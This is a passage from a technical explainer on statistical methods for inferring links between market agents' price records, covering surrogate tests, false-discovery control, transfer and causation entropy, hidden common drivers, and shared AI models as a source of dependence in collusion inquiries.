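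The choice of shift also determines what the test can show. If both shops raise their prices every evening, a shift of seven hours separates the two rises and makes the real record look unusual. A shift of whole days keeps the rises aligned, so the real record stands out only if the two shops share something beyond the time of day.

For transfer entropy, a surrogate should break the timing between source and target but keep the structure of each. *Transfer Entropy Rate Through Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (Restrepo, Mateos and Schlotthauer, 2019) does this by pairing short stretches of the source's history with the wrong moments in the target, while leaving the target's own past intact. It also uses the surrogates to correct the estimate for bias. In its simulation of one chaotic system driving another, the corrected estimate first rose with the coupling strength, then fell to zero once the coupling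 was strong enough to synchronise the systems.

Permutations and time shifts destroy the alignment that a common driver creates. If the wholesale cost rises at 10:13 and both shops respond, shuffling or shifting B's record separates the two responses. The real record will show stronger dependence than nearly all the surrogates, even though neither shop reacted to the other. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore shows that the records are dependent, but doesn't show that the shops are coupled. Adding more surrogates makes the p-value more precise but doesn't change what it means, and a longer record doesn't remove dependence that comes from a shared model.

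### Testing 780 pairs

Forty shops form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. A test at the 5 per cent level links one unrelated pair in 20 by chance, on average, so a map of 40 unrelated shops would have about 39 false links. Transfer entropy needs a test in each direction, which doubles the expected number to 78.

Some published networks were built without correcting for the number of pairs tested. In *Core-Periphery Dynamics in Market-Conditioned Financial Networks*, Mukhia, Ansari and colleagues (2026) studied 200 large stocks in each of four countries around the market crash of early 2020. They subtracted the effect of each country's market index, sorted the remaining returns into 16 bins, and tested each pair with 100 shuffles at the 5 per cent level. Two hundred stocks form 19,900 pairs, so about 995 unrelated pairs could pass in each period. They then kept only a tree of the strongest links, which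 probably removed most of the false ones. But plug-in estimates are biased further upward in a short crash period than in a longer one, so the strength of links is hard to compare between periods.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 780 pairs, a p-value would have to be below 0.000064. Measuring a value that small takes at least 15,600 surrogates per pair, or more than 12 million estimates in total. The correction also discards many real links.

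Antonopoulos instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false links among those on the map, with a procedure that Benjamini and Yekutieli published in 2001. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th value with

i × q / (m × c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m,

and q is the chosen false discovery rate. The analyst finds the last p-value at or below its limit, and draws a link for that pair and for every pair before it. With 780 pairs, c is about 7.24. If q is 5 per cent, the hundredth-smallest p-value has to be no more than 0.00089. The factor c keeps the procedure valid when the tests are related to one another, as they are here, because each shop's series enters 39 of them.

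Antonopoulos designed the method to avoid an arbitrary threshold. Earlier methods sorted the pairs by their estimates and set the threshold where the estimates jumped suddenly from weak to strong. He notes that the currency and stock-index data used in *Inference of forex and stock-index financial networks* (Goh, Hasim and Antonopoulos, 2017) had no single clear jump.

He estimates the mutual information rate by dividing the binned mutual information by the time the pair of series takes to lose the memory of its starting state. To find this time, he lays a grid over the joint values of the two series, records which cells the pair moves between, and counts the steps between the two cells that are furthest apart. This reasoning comes from chaotic systems, which spread quickly over the whole grid. Prices that a shop holds for days may not spread this way.

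He tested the method on simulated systems whose links he knew. The results below use ten surrogates per pair, the loosest setting.

| Simulated system | Units | Observations needed | False links remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated normal variables | 9 | about 20,000 | none |
| Coupled circle maps | 16 | about 50,000 | none |
| Coupled logistic maps | 30 | about 40,000 | none |
| Noisy coupled oscillators | 16 | about 8,000 | none |
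| Coupled Lorenz systems | 16 | about 70,000 | about a tenth of unlinked pairs |

The circle and logistic maps are simple equations that produce chaotic series, and the Lorenz system is a chaotic model that began as a simplified description of the weather. The method found every true link in all five cases, but the list of true links for the normal variables left out a weakly correlated pair, so missing that pair counted as a success. With 100 or 1,000 surrogates, the method needed only about 4,000 observations of the normal variables. For the oscillators, it worked better with changes in phase than with the phases themselves.

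In the Lorenz systems, false links remained at the loosest setting and became slightly more common after about 130,000 observations, possibly because weak indirect dependence becomes detectable in a longer record. Each tenfold increase in the number of surrogates reduced the false links by about a factor of ten.

The false discovery procedure probably contributes little to this improvement. With ten surrogates, every p-value is a multiple of 0.1, and Antonopoulos sets q at one hundredth of the significance level, or 0.001. A pair therefore fails if even one surrogate matches it, but if it beats all ten, its p-value is zero and it passes however many other pairs there are. An unrelated pair would beat ten realistic surrogates about once in 11 tries, so 780 such pairs would produce about 71 false links. With 1,000 surrogates, they would produce fewer than one. Mukhia and colleagues use a safer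 formula that adds one to both the number of matching surrogates and the total, so no p-value can be zero. With that formula and Antonopoulos's q, ten surrogates could never produce a link.

The records in these tests are also very long. Collecting 50,000 hourly prices takes almost six years, and few pricing agents will keep the same rules for that long. Recording prices every minute would produce the same number in five weeks, but would add much new information only for agents that change their prices often.

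### Removing indirect links

A pairwise significance test cannot show whether a link is direct. In the copying market where A influences B and B influences C, the transfer entropy from A to C is 0.047 bits. A Gaussian test would nearly always detect this in 500 steps, and more reliably in a longer record, so the map would include a false direct link from A to C.

Sun and Bollt (2015), in *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, remove such links with a measure they call *causation entropy*. Given a set S of series, the causation entropy from A to B is

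C(A→B|S) = H(B(t)|S⁻) − H(B(t)|S⁻,A⁻),

where S⁻ is the past of every series in S. If S contains only B, this is transfer entropy. If S contains B and other agents, it is conditional transfer entropy. Sun and Bollt simulated a chain of three chaotic units and found positive transfer entropy from the first to the last. The causation entropy was close to zero once S included the middle unit.

They found another kind of false link when units responded mainly to their neighbours. In a pricing version, shops X and Y each set a price almost entirely from the other's previous price, and shop Z copies both. Z's latest price helps predict X's next price because Z and Y have both copied the same earlier price of X's, and X is about to copy it back from Y. If the analyst uses only one past price of X, transfer entropy gives a link from Z to X, but including Y in S removes it.

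Conditioning on all 38 other shops would make the bias enormous, so Sun and Bollt build S gradually. They start with the series most informative about the target, add whichever series contributes most beyond those already chosen, and stop when the gain is close to zero. A shuffle test can set the threshold for stopping. The search may stop too early if a shop follows the exclusive-or rule, because neither of the rivals that shop responds to is informative alone.

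### Combining ordinary and conditional rates

Conditioning removes links that run through a third agent, but it can also create a false link between A and B if the other 38 shops include a collider, a shop that both A and B influence. Raiola, Nicoletti and Busiello (2026), in *Resolving the backbone of multiscale interactions through mutual information rates*, use this effect as evidence by comparing two rates for each pair. The *ordinary rate* is the mutual information rate between the two series. The *conditional rate* is the information per unit of time they still share given the full records of all the other processes.

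For Gaussian processes, both rates come from a single matrix S(ω), which contains the power spectrum of every process and the cross-spectrum of every pair. The ordinary rate uses the coherence formula from the previous section. The conditional rate puts *partial coherence* into the same integral:

|P_AB(ω)|² / [P_AA(ω) P_BB(ω)],

where P is the inverse of S. In a linear system with independent noise, P_AB can differ from zero only if one of the two processes affects the other directly or both directly affect the same third process. Raiola and colleagues proved that, in a tree, the two rates follow this pattern.

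| Relation between two processes | Ordinary rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| Directly linked | positive | positive |
| Both drive a common target | zero | positive |
| Share a common ancestor, with no direct link | positive | zero |
| None of these | zero | zero |

An ancestor of a process is anything that influences it, directly or through others, and each process also counts as its own ancestor. The third row therefore covers both a fork and the two ends of a chain. In the copying chain, A and B have an ordinary rate of 0.2075 bits per step and a conditional rate of 0.161, as do B and C, so both pairs are linked on the map. A and C have an ordinary rate of 0.047 bits and a conditional rate of zero, so they are not linked.

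A common target gives the opposite result. Suppose A and B make unrelated price changes, each with variance 1, and C's next change is the sum of theirs plus noise of variance 1. The ordinary rate between A and B is zero, but the conditional rate is 0.2075 bits. An investigator who used only conditional rates would wrongly link A to B.

In a real record, neither rate will be exactly zero, so the investigator still needs surrogates and a correction for testing many pairs. The method also requires inverting the matrix of spectra, which Raiola and colleagues estimate by cutting each record into segments and averaging the results. For 40 shops, the estimated matrix has no inverse unless there are at least 40 segments. If the segments don't overlap, 500 hours would give 40 segments of about 12 hours each, too short to show even a daily cycle.

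### Finding direction from timescales

Both rates are symmetric, so on their own they usually do not show the direction of a link, and they cannot distinguish a chain from a fork with the same middle process. Raiola and colleagues find the directions by comparing how quickly the processes change.

In their model, each process drifts back to its average level over its own characteristic time, while other processes and random noise push it away. The ordinary rate, measured per unit of the slower process's time, depends on which process drives the other. As their speeds move further apart, the rate approaches a fixed limit if the fast process is driving, because the slow one smooths out most of its rapid movements. If the slow process is driving, the rate grows without limit, because the fast one can follow it in ever finer detail.

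With equal noise, a coupling strength of 1 and one process ten times as fast as the other, their formulas give a rate of 0.35 bits when the fast process drives the slow one and 1.67 bits when the slow one drives the fast one. If one process is 100 times as fast, the rates are 0.36 and 6.53 bits. Raiola and colleagues label each pair 0 if the rate vanishes as the separation between the processes' speeds grows, 1 if it approaches a positive limit and 2 if it grows without limit. Once the two rates have been used to identify a direct link, a label of 1 means that the faster process drives the slower one, and a label of 2 means the reverse.

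These labels don't always identify the tree. With three processes there are 12 possible trees, and two of them have identical labels. In one, a chain, the medium-speed process drives the fastest, which drives the slowest. In the other, a fork, the medium-speed process drives both of the others. The conditional rates distinguish the two. In the chain, the medium-speed and slowest processes share no information once the fastest is known. In the fork, the fastest and slowest share no information once the medium-speed process is known.

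Timescales could help an investigator if one shop changes its price every few minutes and another changes its price over several weeks. But many competing sellers use similar software, and timescales don't help distinguish agents that react at similar speeds. A single record also gives only one value of each rate, not a limit, so the investigator has to judge whether the higher rates are clearly separate from the lower ones.

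### Trees, loops and missing processes

Raiola and colleagues' result is exact for trees, networks in which only one path connects any two processes. Each combination of labels and conditional rates then corresponds to one network, however many processes there are, and the same is true of several separate trees. Finding the links without their directions doesn't require widely separated timescales.

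If a network has loops, several different networks can match the same evidence. Raiola and colleagues counted the matches for networks of three to five processes and found that ambiguity grew with each extra link, although a fair share of the networks remained unique. Loops can also produce false links. Suppose, as could easily happen in an ordinary market, that shops A and B both follow a recorded wholesale cost, and C follows both A and B. If all the influences and noise terms have equal strength, A and B have an ordinary rate of 0.2075 bits because of the cost, and an equal conditional rate because of C. Both rates are positive, as they would be for a direct link, even though neither shop reacts to the other.

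The proof also assumes that influence runs in only one direction along each link. The exact result therefore does not cover rivals that match each other's prices, the case of most interest in a collusion inquiry. The two rates can still provide evidence about such a pair, but they are not guaranteed to fit only one network.

Every process must also be in the record. If the wholesale cost is missing, A and B will look directly linked. The remaining assumptions are that the system is linear and Gaussian, that its behaviour is stable over time and that each process has its own independent noise.

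Raiola and colleagues tested some of these conditions in simulations of up to 100 million steps. With long enough records, the method recovered the expected labels even when the timescales were only moderately separated. Weak nonlinearity lowered the rates, but the high ones stayed distinct from the low ones. When the influence of one process on another levelled off sharply, the order of the rates changed and the high and low rates were no longer distinct. A rival's influence on a pricing agent levels off in roughly this way when the agent follows the rival's price only up to a cap.

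### Networks of stocks

Financial researchers have used these measures mostly on stock returns. Fiedor (2014), in *Mutual Information Rate-Based Networks in Financial Markets*, studied daily returns of 15 Warsaw stocks from 2009 to 2012 and 91 New York stocks from 2003 to 2013. He sorted the returns into four or ten groups of equal size, then estimated the mutual information rate between each pair of stocks with a method from data compression that measures how quickly new patterns appear in each series and in the two combined.

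Fiedor then built a *minimum spanning tree*, which joins all the stocks through the strongest links that do not form a loop, and compared it with the usual tree based on correlations. For Warsaw, the correlation between the two trees was −0.19 with four groups and 0.22 with ten. For New York, the figures were 0.05 and 0.01. Fiedor concluded that nonlinear dependence matters to the structure of the market. Estimation error could also explain the weak match between the two trees, because he did not test the links against surrogates and the Warsaw result changed with the number of groups. He preferred four groups to ten and advised against using the method with fewer than 500 observations, or about two years of daily returns.

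A minimum spanning tree of 91 stocks has 90 links even if every return is random, so its shape is not evidence that the market is structured as a tree. In *Partial Mutual Information Analysis of Financial Networks* (2014), Fiedor measured the dependence between two stocks conditional on a third, expecting this to bring the network closer to the market's real structure.

The nodes in these networks are stocks, not agents. A stock's return reflects the orders of everyone who trades it, and one trading agent may buy and sell hundreds of stocks. A link between two banks' shares could come from news about interest rates, from one fund trading both, or from many agents following similar rules. In none of these cases would the link show that one agent reacts to another.

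No published study appears to have applied the mutual information rate, transfer entropy or causation entropy to the action logs of deployed AI trading or pricing agents. The evidence that these methods work comes mainly from simulations, where researchers know the true links. An investigator studying a live market would have no known links to check the inferred network against.

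## Common market drivers: what conditioning can and cannot remove

Conditioning removes an indirect link only if the investigator has a record of whatever the link runs through. In a live market, that record is often missing or inaccurate. For example, two trading agents may read the same private news feed, or two shops may buy from the same supplier, which keeps its price list confidential. The investigator then has to judge whether an unseen driver could explain the link, and whether conditioning on a substitute for the missing record would remove it.

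### Two markets with identical records

In the copying market, A's price changes are white noise with a variance of 2, and each of B's changes is half of A's previous change plus noise. Now consider a news market, in which neither agent ever sees the other's price. Both agents read the same news, Z, which is white noise with a variance of 1. A's agent responds one step after each item appears, and B's agent takes two steps:

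A(t) = Z(t−1) + U(t),

B(t) = Z(t−2) + V(t).

U and V stand for each shop's private reasons for changing its price, such as running low on stock. They are independent white noise, each with a variance of 1.

Both A and B then have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. A(t−1) and B(t) both contain the news item Z(t−2), so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 0.5. No other two values share a term, so every other covariance is zero. The copying market has the same variances and the same covariance of 0.5 × 2 = 1 between A's change and B's next one, and its other covariances are also zero. Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two markets generate a record of any length with the same probability.

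Therefore, no statistic calculated from the two action series can distinguish these markets. In both, the mutual information rate and the transfer entropy from A to B are 0.2075 bits per step, and the transfer entropy from B to A is zero. Even a classifier trained on millions of labelled records from the two markets could not identify which one produced a new record.

Mixtures of copying and news-reading also fit the same records. Suppose A follows the news as before, and B responds both to A and to the news:

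B(t) = c A(t−1) + (1 − 2c) Z(t−2) + noise,

where c is the strength of the coupling and the noise has a variance of 1 + 2c − 2c². The distribution of the two action series is the same for every c between about −0.37 and 1.37. If c is 0, this is the news market, and if c is 0.5, B only copies A. If c is 1, B copies A's changes in full but subtracts the part that came from the news. If c is −0.3, B moves *against* A, and its strong response to the news hides this. The records therefore don't reveal even the sign of the coupling. Hochsprung, Runge and Gerhardus (2025), in *Using Time Structure to Estimate Causal Effects*, state the general rule: without further assumptions, a hidden driver of both cause and effect could account for any share of the dependence between them.

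A record of the news resolves the ambiguity. In the news market, once the investigator knows Z, the only remaining variation in the two series comes from U and V, which are independent, so the conditional mutual information is zero. But if B copies A, it also copies the changes that A made for private reasons, which the news does not explain. With c at 0.5, 0.111 bits per step remain after conditioning on Z. All 0.2075 bits would remain if A's changes were independent of the news. Regressing B's change on A's previous change and the news item recovers c.

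### Speed and accuracy can look like leadership

In the news market, A's agent reads the news one step before B's, so an investigator who calculated transfer entropy would wrongly conclude that B follows A. If shop B bought a feed that let its agent respond with no delay, the direction would reverse, and B would appear to lead by the same 0.2075 bits. If both agents had the same delay, all of the dependence would move into the instantaneous term. On an exchange, where firms compete to react first, a map of "influence" based on transfer entropy could easily be ranking firms by the speed of their connections.

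Agents with equal delays can also seem to lead or follow because one of them has better information. Suppose the wholesale cost has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with its previous value. Shop A's price tracks the cost exactly. Shop B's price tracks an estimate of the cost made at the same moment, with an independent error that also has a variance of 1. A forecast of B's next price from B's own past has an error variance of 1.6. Adding A's past reduces this to 1.36, because A's prices reveal the true cost. The transfer entropy from A to B is ½ log₂(1.6/1.36) = 0.117 bits. The transfer entropy from B to A is zero, because B's past adds nothing to a forecast of A's next price once A's latest price is known.

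The measured direction of influence can also be misleading when the coupling is real. In *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems*, Del Tatto, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) simulated two variables that affected each other symmetrically. Transfer entropy was equal in both directions when the variables had the same friction. When one variable had ten times less friction, and so settled much faster, transfer entropy ran almost entirely from the slow variable to the fast one, because the slow variable retained information about the system's state for longer. Similarly, if one shop changes its price weekly and another hourly, transfer entropy might show influence running only from the slower shop to the faster one, even if they influence each other equally.

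Del Tatto and colleagues then added a third variable and left it out of the analysis. In one system, this hidden variable changed so slowly that it acted as a common driver over long periods. Transfer entropy suggested a long-lasting influence of the first variable on the second, much as it had without a hidden driver. The error showed up only when the researchers set the first variable by hand and found that its effect on the second faded far sooner than transfer entropy had implied.

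### Inaccurate records of the news

An investigator rarely has exactly the information that the agents used. A public archive may contain most of the stories on a private feed, and a published cost index may be close to what two shops pay. Suppose the investigator's record of the news equals the real news, Z, plus noise with a variance of 0.25, so that the record has a correlation of 0.89 with Z.

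In the news market, the record explains 80 per cent of the variance in the news, leaving a variance of 0.2. Both agents respond to this unexplained part, so their remaining covariance is also 0.2. Each agent also has private noise with a variance of 1, so its remaining variance is 1.2. The partial correlation, the correlation left after conditioning on the record, is therefore 0.2/1.2, or 1/6, which corresponds to about 0.02 bits of mutual information. This is *residual dependence*, the dependence left between two agents' actions after an observer has removed what known drivers explain. Here it comes entirely from the inaccuracy of the record.

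More generally, a noise variance of s leaves a partial correlation of s/(1 + 2s) in this market. The table shows how many observations a standard test at the 5 per cent level needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this correlation.

| Noise variance in the record of the news | Correlation left | Information left (bits) | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record at all | 0.50 | 0.2075 | about 30 |
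| 1 | 0.33 | 0.0850 | about 70 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.0203 | about 280 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.0015 | about 3,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.00007 | about 82,000 |

With a noise variance of 0.25, three weeks of hourly prices would give a significant result 96 per cent of the time, even though neither agent sees the other's price. A longer record strengthens this false finding, because more data reduces sampling error but not the error in each news item, so the estimate converges on the wrong value. An investigator who waited another month and saw the p-value fall could easily mistake this for confirmation of coordination.

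Better measurement helps more than a longer record. Averaging five sources whose errors are independent would reduce the noise variance from 0.25 to 0.05 and the residual correlation from 0.17 to 0.045. Averaging five news sites that rewrite the same agency's reports would not do this, because they repeat its errors.

Investigators can also use the formula in reverse to calculate how inaccurate a record would have to be to explain what they found. A partial correlation of 0.3 would require a noise variance of 0.75, if the agents respond to the news as they do here. An error that large is unlikely in supplier invoices but plausible in a computer's score of how positive the day's headlines were.

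A precise record can still fail as a control. If every item is dated one step late and the investigator conditions only on the item that appears to match, all 0.2075 bits of dependence remain, because successive items are unrelated. Conditioning on several earlier and later items as well fixes this, but each extra variable makes estimation harder. A control can also fail if the regression assumes the wrong form of response. If two agents both raise their prices after any large piece of news, good or bad, an ordinary linear regression on the news removes none of the dependence.

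Noise in the agents' own records instead hides real links. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, simulated a chain of five processes and ran Granger tests on 500 noisy observations of each. The tests found every true link when the noise had a standard deviation of 1 or less, but only 38 per cent of them when it was 2. Exchanges and shops record orders and posted prices almost exactly, so inaccurate records of drivers are probably the greater problem in a market investigation.

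### The market price as a control

The market price is a flawed substitute for a missing record of the news. It is public and precisely time-stamped, and it usually responds within moments to anything that matters, but orders also move it, which makes it a collider for the agents who placed them.

If the price change is the sum of two unrelated orders and some noise, each with a variance of 1, conditioning on the price change gives the orders a correlation of −0.5. Their conditional mutual information is then 0.2075 bits, as in the earlier example of a common target. The real coupling in the copying market gives the same value, and mutual information cannot distinguish the two because it does not depend on the sign of the correlation.

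The price also affects later orders, so whether it is a good control depends on when the investigator measures it. Suppose each agent's order is 0.3 times the previous price change plus an independent private component with a variance of 1. The two orders, plus noise, then produce the next price change. Neither agent responds directly to the other's current order. The correlation between their orders in the same step depends on the controls as follows.

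| Controls | Correlation between the two orders |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Previous price change | 0 |
| Price change in the same step | −0.44 |
| Both price changes | −0.50 |

Conditioning on the previous price change gives the right answer because that change is a common driver of the agents' orders, but including the price change that the orders themselves produce, which is a common effect, gives a wrong answer whatever else the investigator controls for. If the record has one row per minute and the agents respond within seconds, the price change in each row is partly a cause of the orders and partly an effect of them, so either including it or leaving it out can bias the result.

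If the two actions happen at different times, the price between them can transmit the effect of the first to the second. Suppose A's order moves the price, and B's agent, which sees only the price, trades in response. If A's order, the noise in the price and B's private reasons each have a variance of 1, and each response is one for one, the two orders share 0.29 bits of information. Conditioning on the price change between them reduces this to zero, even though B's order would have been different if A had not traded. Because this control removes real coupling, the investigator should use only prices from before the earlier action. Leaving out news that arrived between the two actions creates no false link, because that news came too late to affect A's order.

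Even conditioning on a price from before both actions can create a false link. Traders often split a large order into pieces and place them over several hours. If A and B are each splitting an order this way for unrelated reasons, their earlier pieces have already moved that price. Conditioning on the price alone can then make their later pieces look related, with the same correlation of −0.5 if the pieces are equal. The investigator can remove this false link by also conditioning on each agent's own earlier orders, as transfer entropy does for the target.

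Market averages have a related fault when they include the agents under study. If an investigator subtracts the average price change of n unrelated shops from each shop's change, the adjusted changes of any two shops will have a correlation of −1/(n − 1). With 40 shops this is only −0.026, but with three it is −0.5. The safest controls are events that neither agent could have affected, such as a central bank's announcement or a fuel price set on a world market.

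### Estimating a hidden driver from many agents

A method that uses only the two action series cannot tell whether one agent is copying the other or both are reacting to the same news, unless it assumes something that rules out one of these explanations. All methods for handling unrecorded drivers make such an assumption, and their usefulness depends on whether it holds in the market being studied.

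*Factor adjustment* assumes that a few hidden drivers affect a large share of the agents. Suppose 40 shops respond to the same news at the same time, each with private noise of variance 1. An investigator examining one pair can use the average price change of the other 38 shops as a record of the news. The noise variance of that average is 1/38, so conditioning on it reduces the pair's correlation from 0.5 to a partial correlation of 1/40. In practice, analysts separate patterns of movement that many series share from links between individual pairs. Elvira describes a version by Basu and colleagues that splits the table of forecasting coefficients into one part that a few shared patterns can reproduce and a second part, the estimated network, that contains only a few links.

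The assumption fails if a driver reaches only a few agents. If two of the 40 shops share a regional supplier, the prices of the other 38 can't be used to adjust for that supplier's prices, and the false link remains. Factor adjustment also works poorly in concentrated markets, where collusion is easiest. With three sellers, only one other shop is left for estimating the effect of shared news on a pair, and adjusting for its prices lowers the pair's correlation only from 0.5 to 0.33.

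A more serious problem is that market-wide coordination can look like a common factor. If 39 shops follow one price leader, nearly all the price series share the leader's moves, and subtracting that shared pattern would remove the evidence of coordination. Factor adjustment therefore works better for finding an unusual pair in a large, competitive market than for finding a cartel that includes everyone.

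*LUCID* (Fesanghary, 2026), a paper from the financial data company Bloomberg, describes a method that first tests whether factor adjustment suits the data. The method forecasts each series from the previous values of all the series, then calculates how much of the variance in the forecast errors the two strongest shared patterns account for. If that share exceeds a threshold based on what unrelated series would produce, the method weakens the shared patterns before looking for links within the same time step. Otherwise, it runs ordinary regression tests on the recorded series. In both cases it returns a network of directed links with delays.

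For 40 shops and 500 observations, the threshold is about 11 per cent of the variance. News that reached all 40 shops would easily exceed it, but a supplier shared by only two would not, so the regression tests could not remove the false link between those two. For three shops and 500 observations, the threshold is slightly over 100 per cent, so LUCID could never detect a driver that all three shared.

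LUCID also leaves delayed links unchanged when it finds a shared driver, because filtering them reduced its accuracy in tests. In the news market the false link is delayed, so agents that read the same news at different speeds could still appear as leaders and followers.

Fesanghary scored LUCID on ten kinds of simulated data, using a measure that combines *precision*, the share of reported links that are real, with *recall*, the share of real links that the method finds. LUCID scored 0.60 out of 1, and the best existing method scored 0.41. For a test closer to a real market, he fitted a model to the prices of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default, on 11 banks, then simulated new series from the model and added known links. An existing method called PCMCI+ had a precision of 0.05, so 19 in 20 of the links it reported were false. Adding LUCID raised precision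 to 0.40 and left recall at 0.61. This is a large improvement, but three in five reported links were still false, even though the data fitted the shared-driver assumption well.

LUCID scored much worse, at 0.35, when strong shared drivers coexisted with many real links within the same step, because weakening the shared patterns also weakened the links. Fesanghary warns that the method still returns a network when its assumptions fail, without any sign of the failure, and advises treating each link as a hypothesis to check against other evidence.

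### Flagging a possible hidden cause

Some methods report where a hidden driver might exist instead of trying to remove it. They link every pair of variables, then delete a link whenever they find a set of recorded variables that makes the pair independent when conditioned on. The pattern of deletions shows which way some of the remaining links must point. One such method, tsFCI, also uses time order, since a later action cannot cause an earlier one, and assumes that the same links repeat at every time step.

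In *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*, Gerhardus and Runge (2020) found that methods of this type miss many real links when series have strong memory, as most prices do. Their alternative, LPCMCI, identifies likely causes early and conditions on them in later tests, which often makes real links easier to detect. It returns a *partial ancestral graph*, a network in which the marks at the ends of each link show what can be inferred from the data. A link with one arrowhead and one plain end means that one variable causes the other, directly or through others. Arrowheads at both ends mean that neither causes the other, so a hidden driver must account for the dependence. A circle means that the data fit either an arrowhead or a plain end at that position.

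For both the news market and the copying market, the correct result is a link from A's change to B's next change, with an arrowhead at B and a circle at A. This link means that A influences B, a hidden driver affects A and B, or both. The two series alone can't distinguish these cases, so they don't justify a plain arrow.

A third series, such as shop A's stock records, can replace the circle if it shows A's private reasons, U, for changing its price. If B copies A, it also copies the price changes A makes when stock runs low, so A's stock and B's next price change have a correlation of 0.35. If both shops only read the news, that correlation is zero, and LPCMCI can put arrowheads at both ends of the link between the two prices. This works only if A's stock levels are unrelated to the news and affect B's price only through A's price. A surge in demand that emptied both shops' shelves would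 break this condition.

Gerhardus and Runge proved that LPCMCI returns the correct partial ancestral graph if its independence tests make no errors, no variable causes itself through a loop, and *faithfulness* holds. Two agents that react to each other over successive steps create no loop, but if both reactions fall within the same recorded minute, the record contains one. Faithfulness means that variables are independent only where the network of causes requires it, never because separate effects happen to cancel.

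If B copies half of each of A's changes and also moves against the news by the full amount, the two effects cancel, and A and B look unrelated. Exact cancellation would be an odd coincidence in most physical systems, but markets may produce something close to it, because traders make money from predictable patterns in prices and weaken those patterns by trading on them.

Even with unlimited data, LPCMCI often cannot narrow the possibilities to a single causal network, as *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) points out. It also assumes that causal relationships stay the same over time, which would not hold for an agent that keeps learning. With finite data, Reiser (2022), in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders*, found that LPCMCI did much better than random guessing but fell far short of perfect detection. It was best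 at detecting how a series depends on its own past and worst at detecting delayed links between series, which an investigator needs to tell who follows whom.

In Fesanghary's simulations, LPCMCI had a precision of 0.23 and a recall of 0.67. These figures understate its value somewhat, because scoring it required turning its marks into simple arrows. It was also computationally demanding, exceeding a 10-gigabyte memory limit on one set of 24 series, and a market of 40 shops could be even harder to analyze.

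### Using the driver's memory

The news market and the copying market match exactly because successive news items are uncorrelated. If each news item instead has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, while the shops' private reasons remain white noise, the markets differ in how B's changes covary with A's earlier changes. The covariance with A's change one step earlier is still 1 in both markets. With A's change two steps earlier, it is 0.8 in the news market but 0.4 in the copying market, where it is half the covariance between successive changes by A.

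Hochsprung and colleagues developed a general method from this kind of pattern. The investigator specifies which series, including hidden ones, affect which others and at what delays. The method then builds linear equations from covariances at different delays, some involving later values of the series. If the equations have a unique solution, solving them gives the size of the direct effect, such as the coupling from A to B, without any record of the hidden driver.

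The method assumes that responses are linear and that the investigator knows the delays in advance. It also requires that the recorded series don't affect the hidden ones. A hidden wholesale cost would break this last condition if the supplier raised it because both shops were ordering more. If the private reasons had the same memory as the news, the two markets would again produce identical records. The method is probably more useful for retail prices, where costs change slowly, than for trading on financial news, which is hard to predict.

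Hochsprung and colleagues used the method to estimate how demand responds to price in the German electricity market, treating wind generation as hidden. They first simulated 27,072 time points with a known effect of −100 megawatts for each extra euro per megawatt-hour. Most versions of the method gave estimates close to this value. The version that made the fewest assumptions about the market was much less precise, with estimates typically between −266 and 70 under one of the models.

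On the real data, several versions gave positive effects, including estimates of 713 and 1,875 megawatts, as if people used more electricity because it cost more. Hochsprung and colleagues conclude that the underlying market models do not fit the data perfectly. An investigator estimating the coupling between two pricing agents would seldom get such a clear warning, because that coupling could plausibly be positive or negative.

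Another approach is to model the hidden drivers as extra series with their own dynamics. Elvira shows that this doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself, because many different hidden systems produce the same distribution of records. Preferring the system with the fewest links selects one of them, but the data fit the others equally well. The investigator has to add outside knowledge, such as which links are impossible. In the news market, for example, a technical log showing that B's agent had no access to A's prices, directly or through anyone else, would settle the question.

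### Methods for deterministic systems

If a system has no randomness, each series preserves a trace of whatever drives it. Sauer and Sugihara (2025), in *Robust methods to detect coupling among nonlinear dynamic time series*, use this to test for hidden drivers. If A drives B, B's recent history is enough to reconstruct A's state, but A's history does not reveal B's. The test finds moments when B's recent history was similar and checks whether A's was similar at those moments too. It then repeats the comparison in the other direction. If a separate test shows that the series are related, but neither history reveals the other's state, they attribute the relationship to a hidden driver.

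This conclusion rests on the absence of a clear relationship in either direction. A short or noisy record can produce the same result even if one agent drives the other. Sauer and Sugihara acknowledge that their tests gradually fail as systems become more random, and agents that respond to unpredictable news fit a deterministic model poorly.

Close matching can also hide the direction of influence. When one simulated Lorenz system drove another moderately, the test found the correct direction. When the connection was three times as strong, the two systems became so closely synchronised that the state of each could be inferred from the other, and the test could no longer distinguish one-way from mutual influence. The same could happen when a pricing agent follows its rival very closely.

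*Unified Causality Analysis Based on the Degrees of Freedom* (Telcs, Kurbucz and Jakovác, 2024) offers a method that allows for some randomness. It counts how many past values an observer needs before further history stops improving the forecast. In a simulated example, two series needed four values each, but the pair needed only six. Unrelated series would have needed eight, and if one had driven the other, the pair would have needed no more than the larger individual count, here four. A total between these limits indicates a hidden common driver.

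The method requires that the driver is not white noise, so it does not apply to the news market. It also assumes that the agents do not influence each other. If one agent drives the other and both also respond to a hidden driver, the method detects the direct influence but not the hidden driver. Telcs and colleagues believe detecting the driver in that case is impossible without additional knowledge of the system. Competing sellers often face the same costs and watch each other's prices, so this combination may well be the usual case.

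## Shared models and shared operators as a source of dependence

The model that two agents run on can be a hidden driver, just as a piece of news or a cost can. If two coffee-machine shops rent the same language model to set their prices, an investigator could record every cost and news item the agents received and still find that their prices move together. The dependence will usually be much stronger if one company operates both shops.

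### How a shared model leaves a trace

A language model turns inputs such as a wholesale cost, a stock level and a supplier's notice into an action, and its training gives it habits that a simple formula doesn't capture. One model might raise prices sharply whenever a notice contains the word "shortage" but barely react to the same facts in different words. Two shops that use this model will overreact to the same notices. Adjusting for the wholesale cost removes the response to cost that almost any seller would have, but the overreaction remains in both shops' prices as residual dependence.

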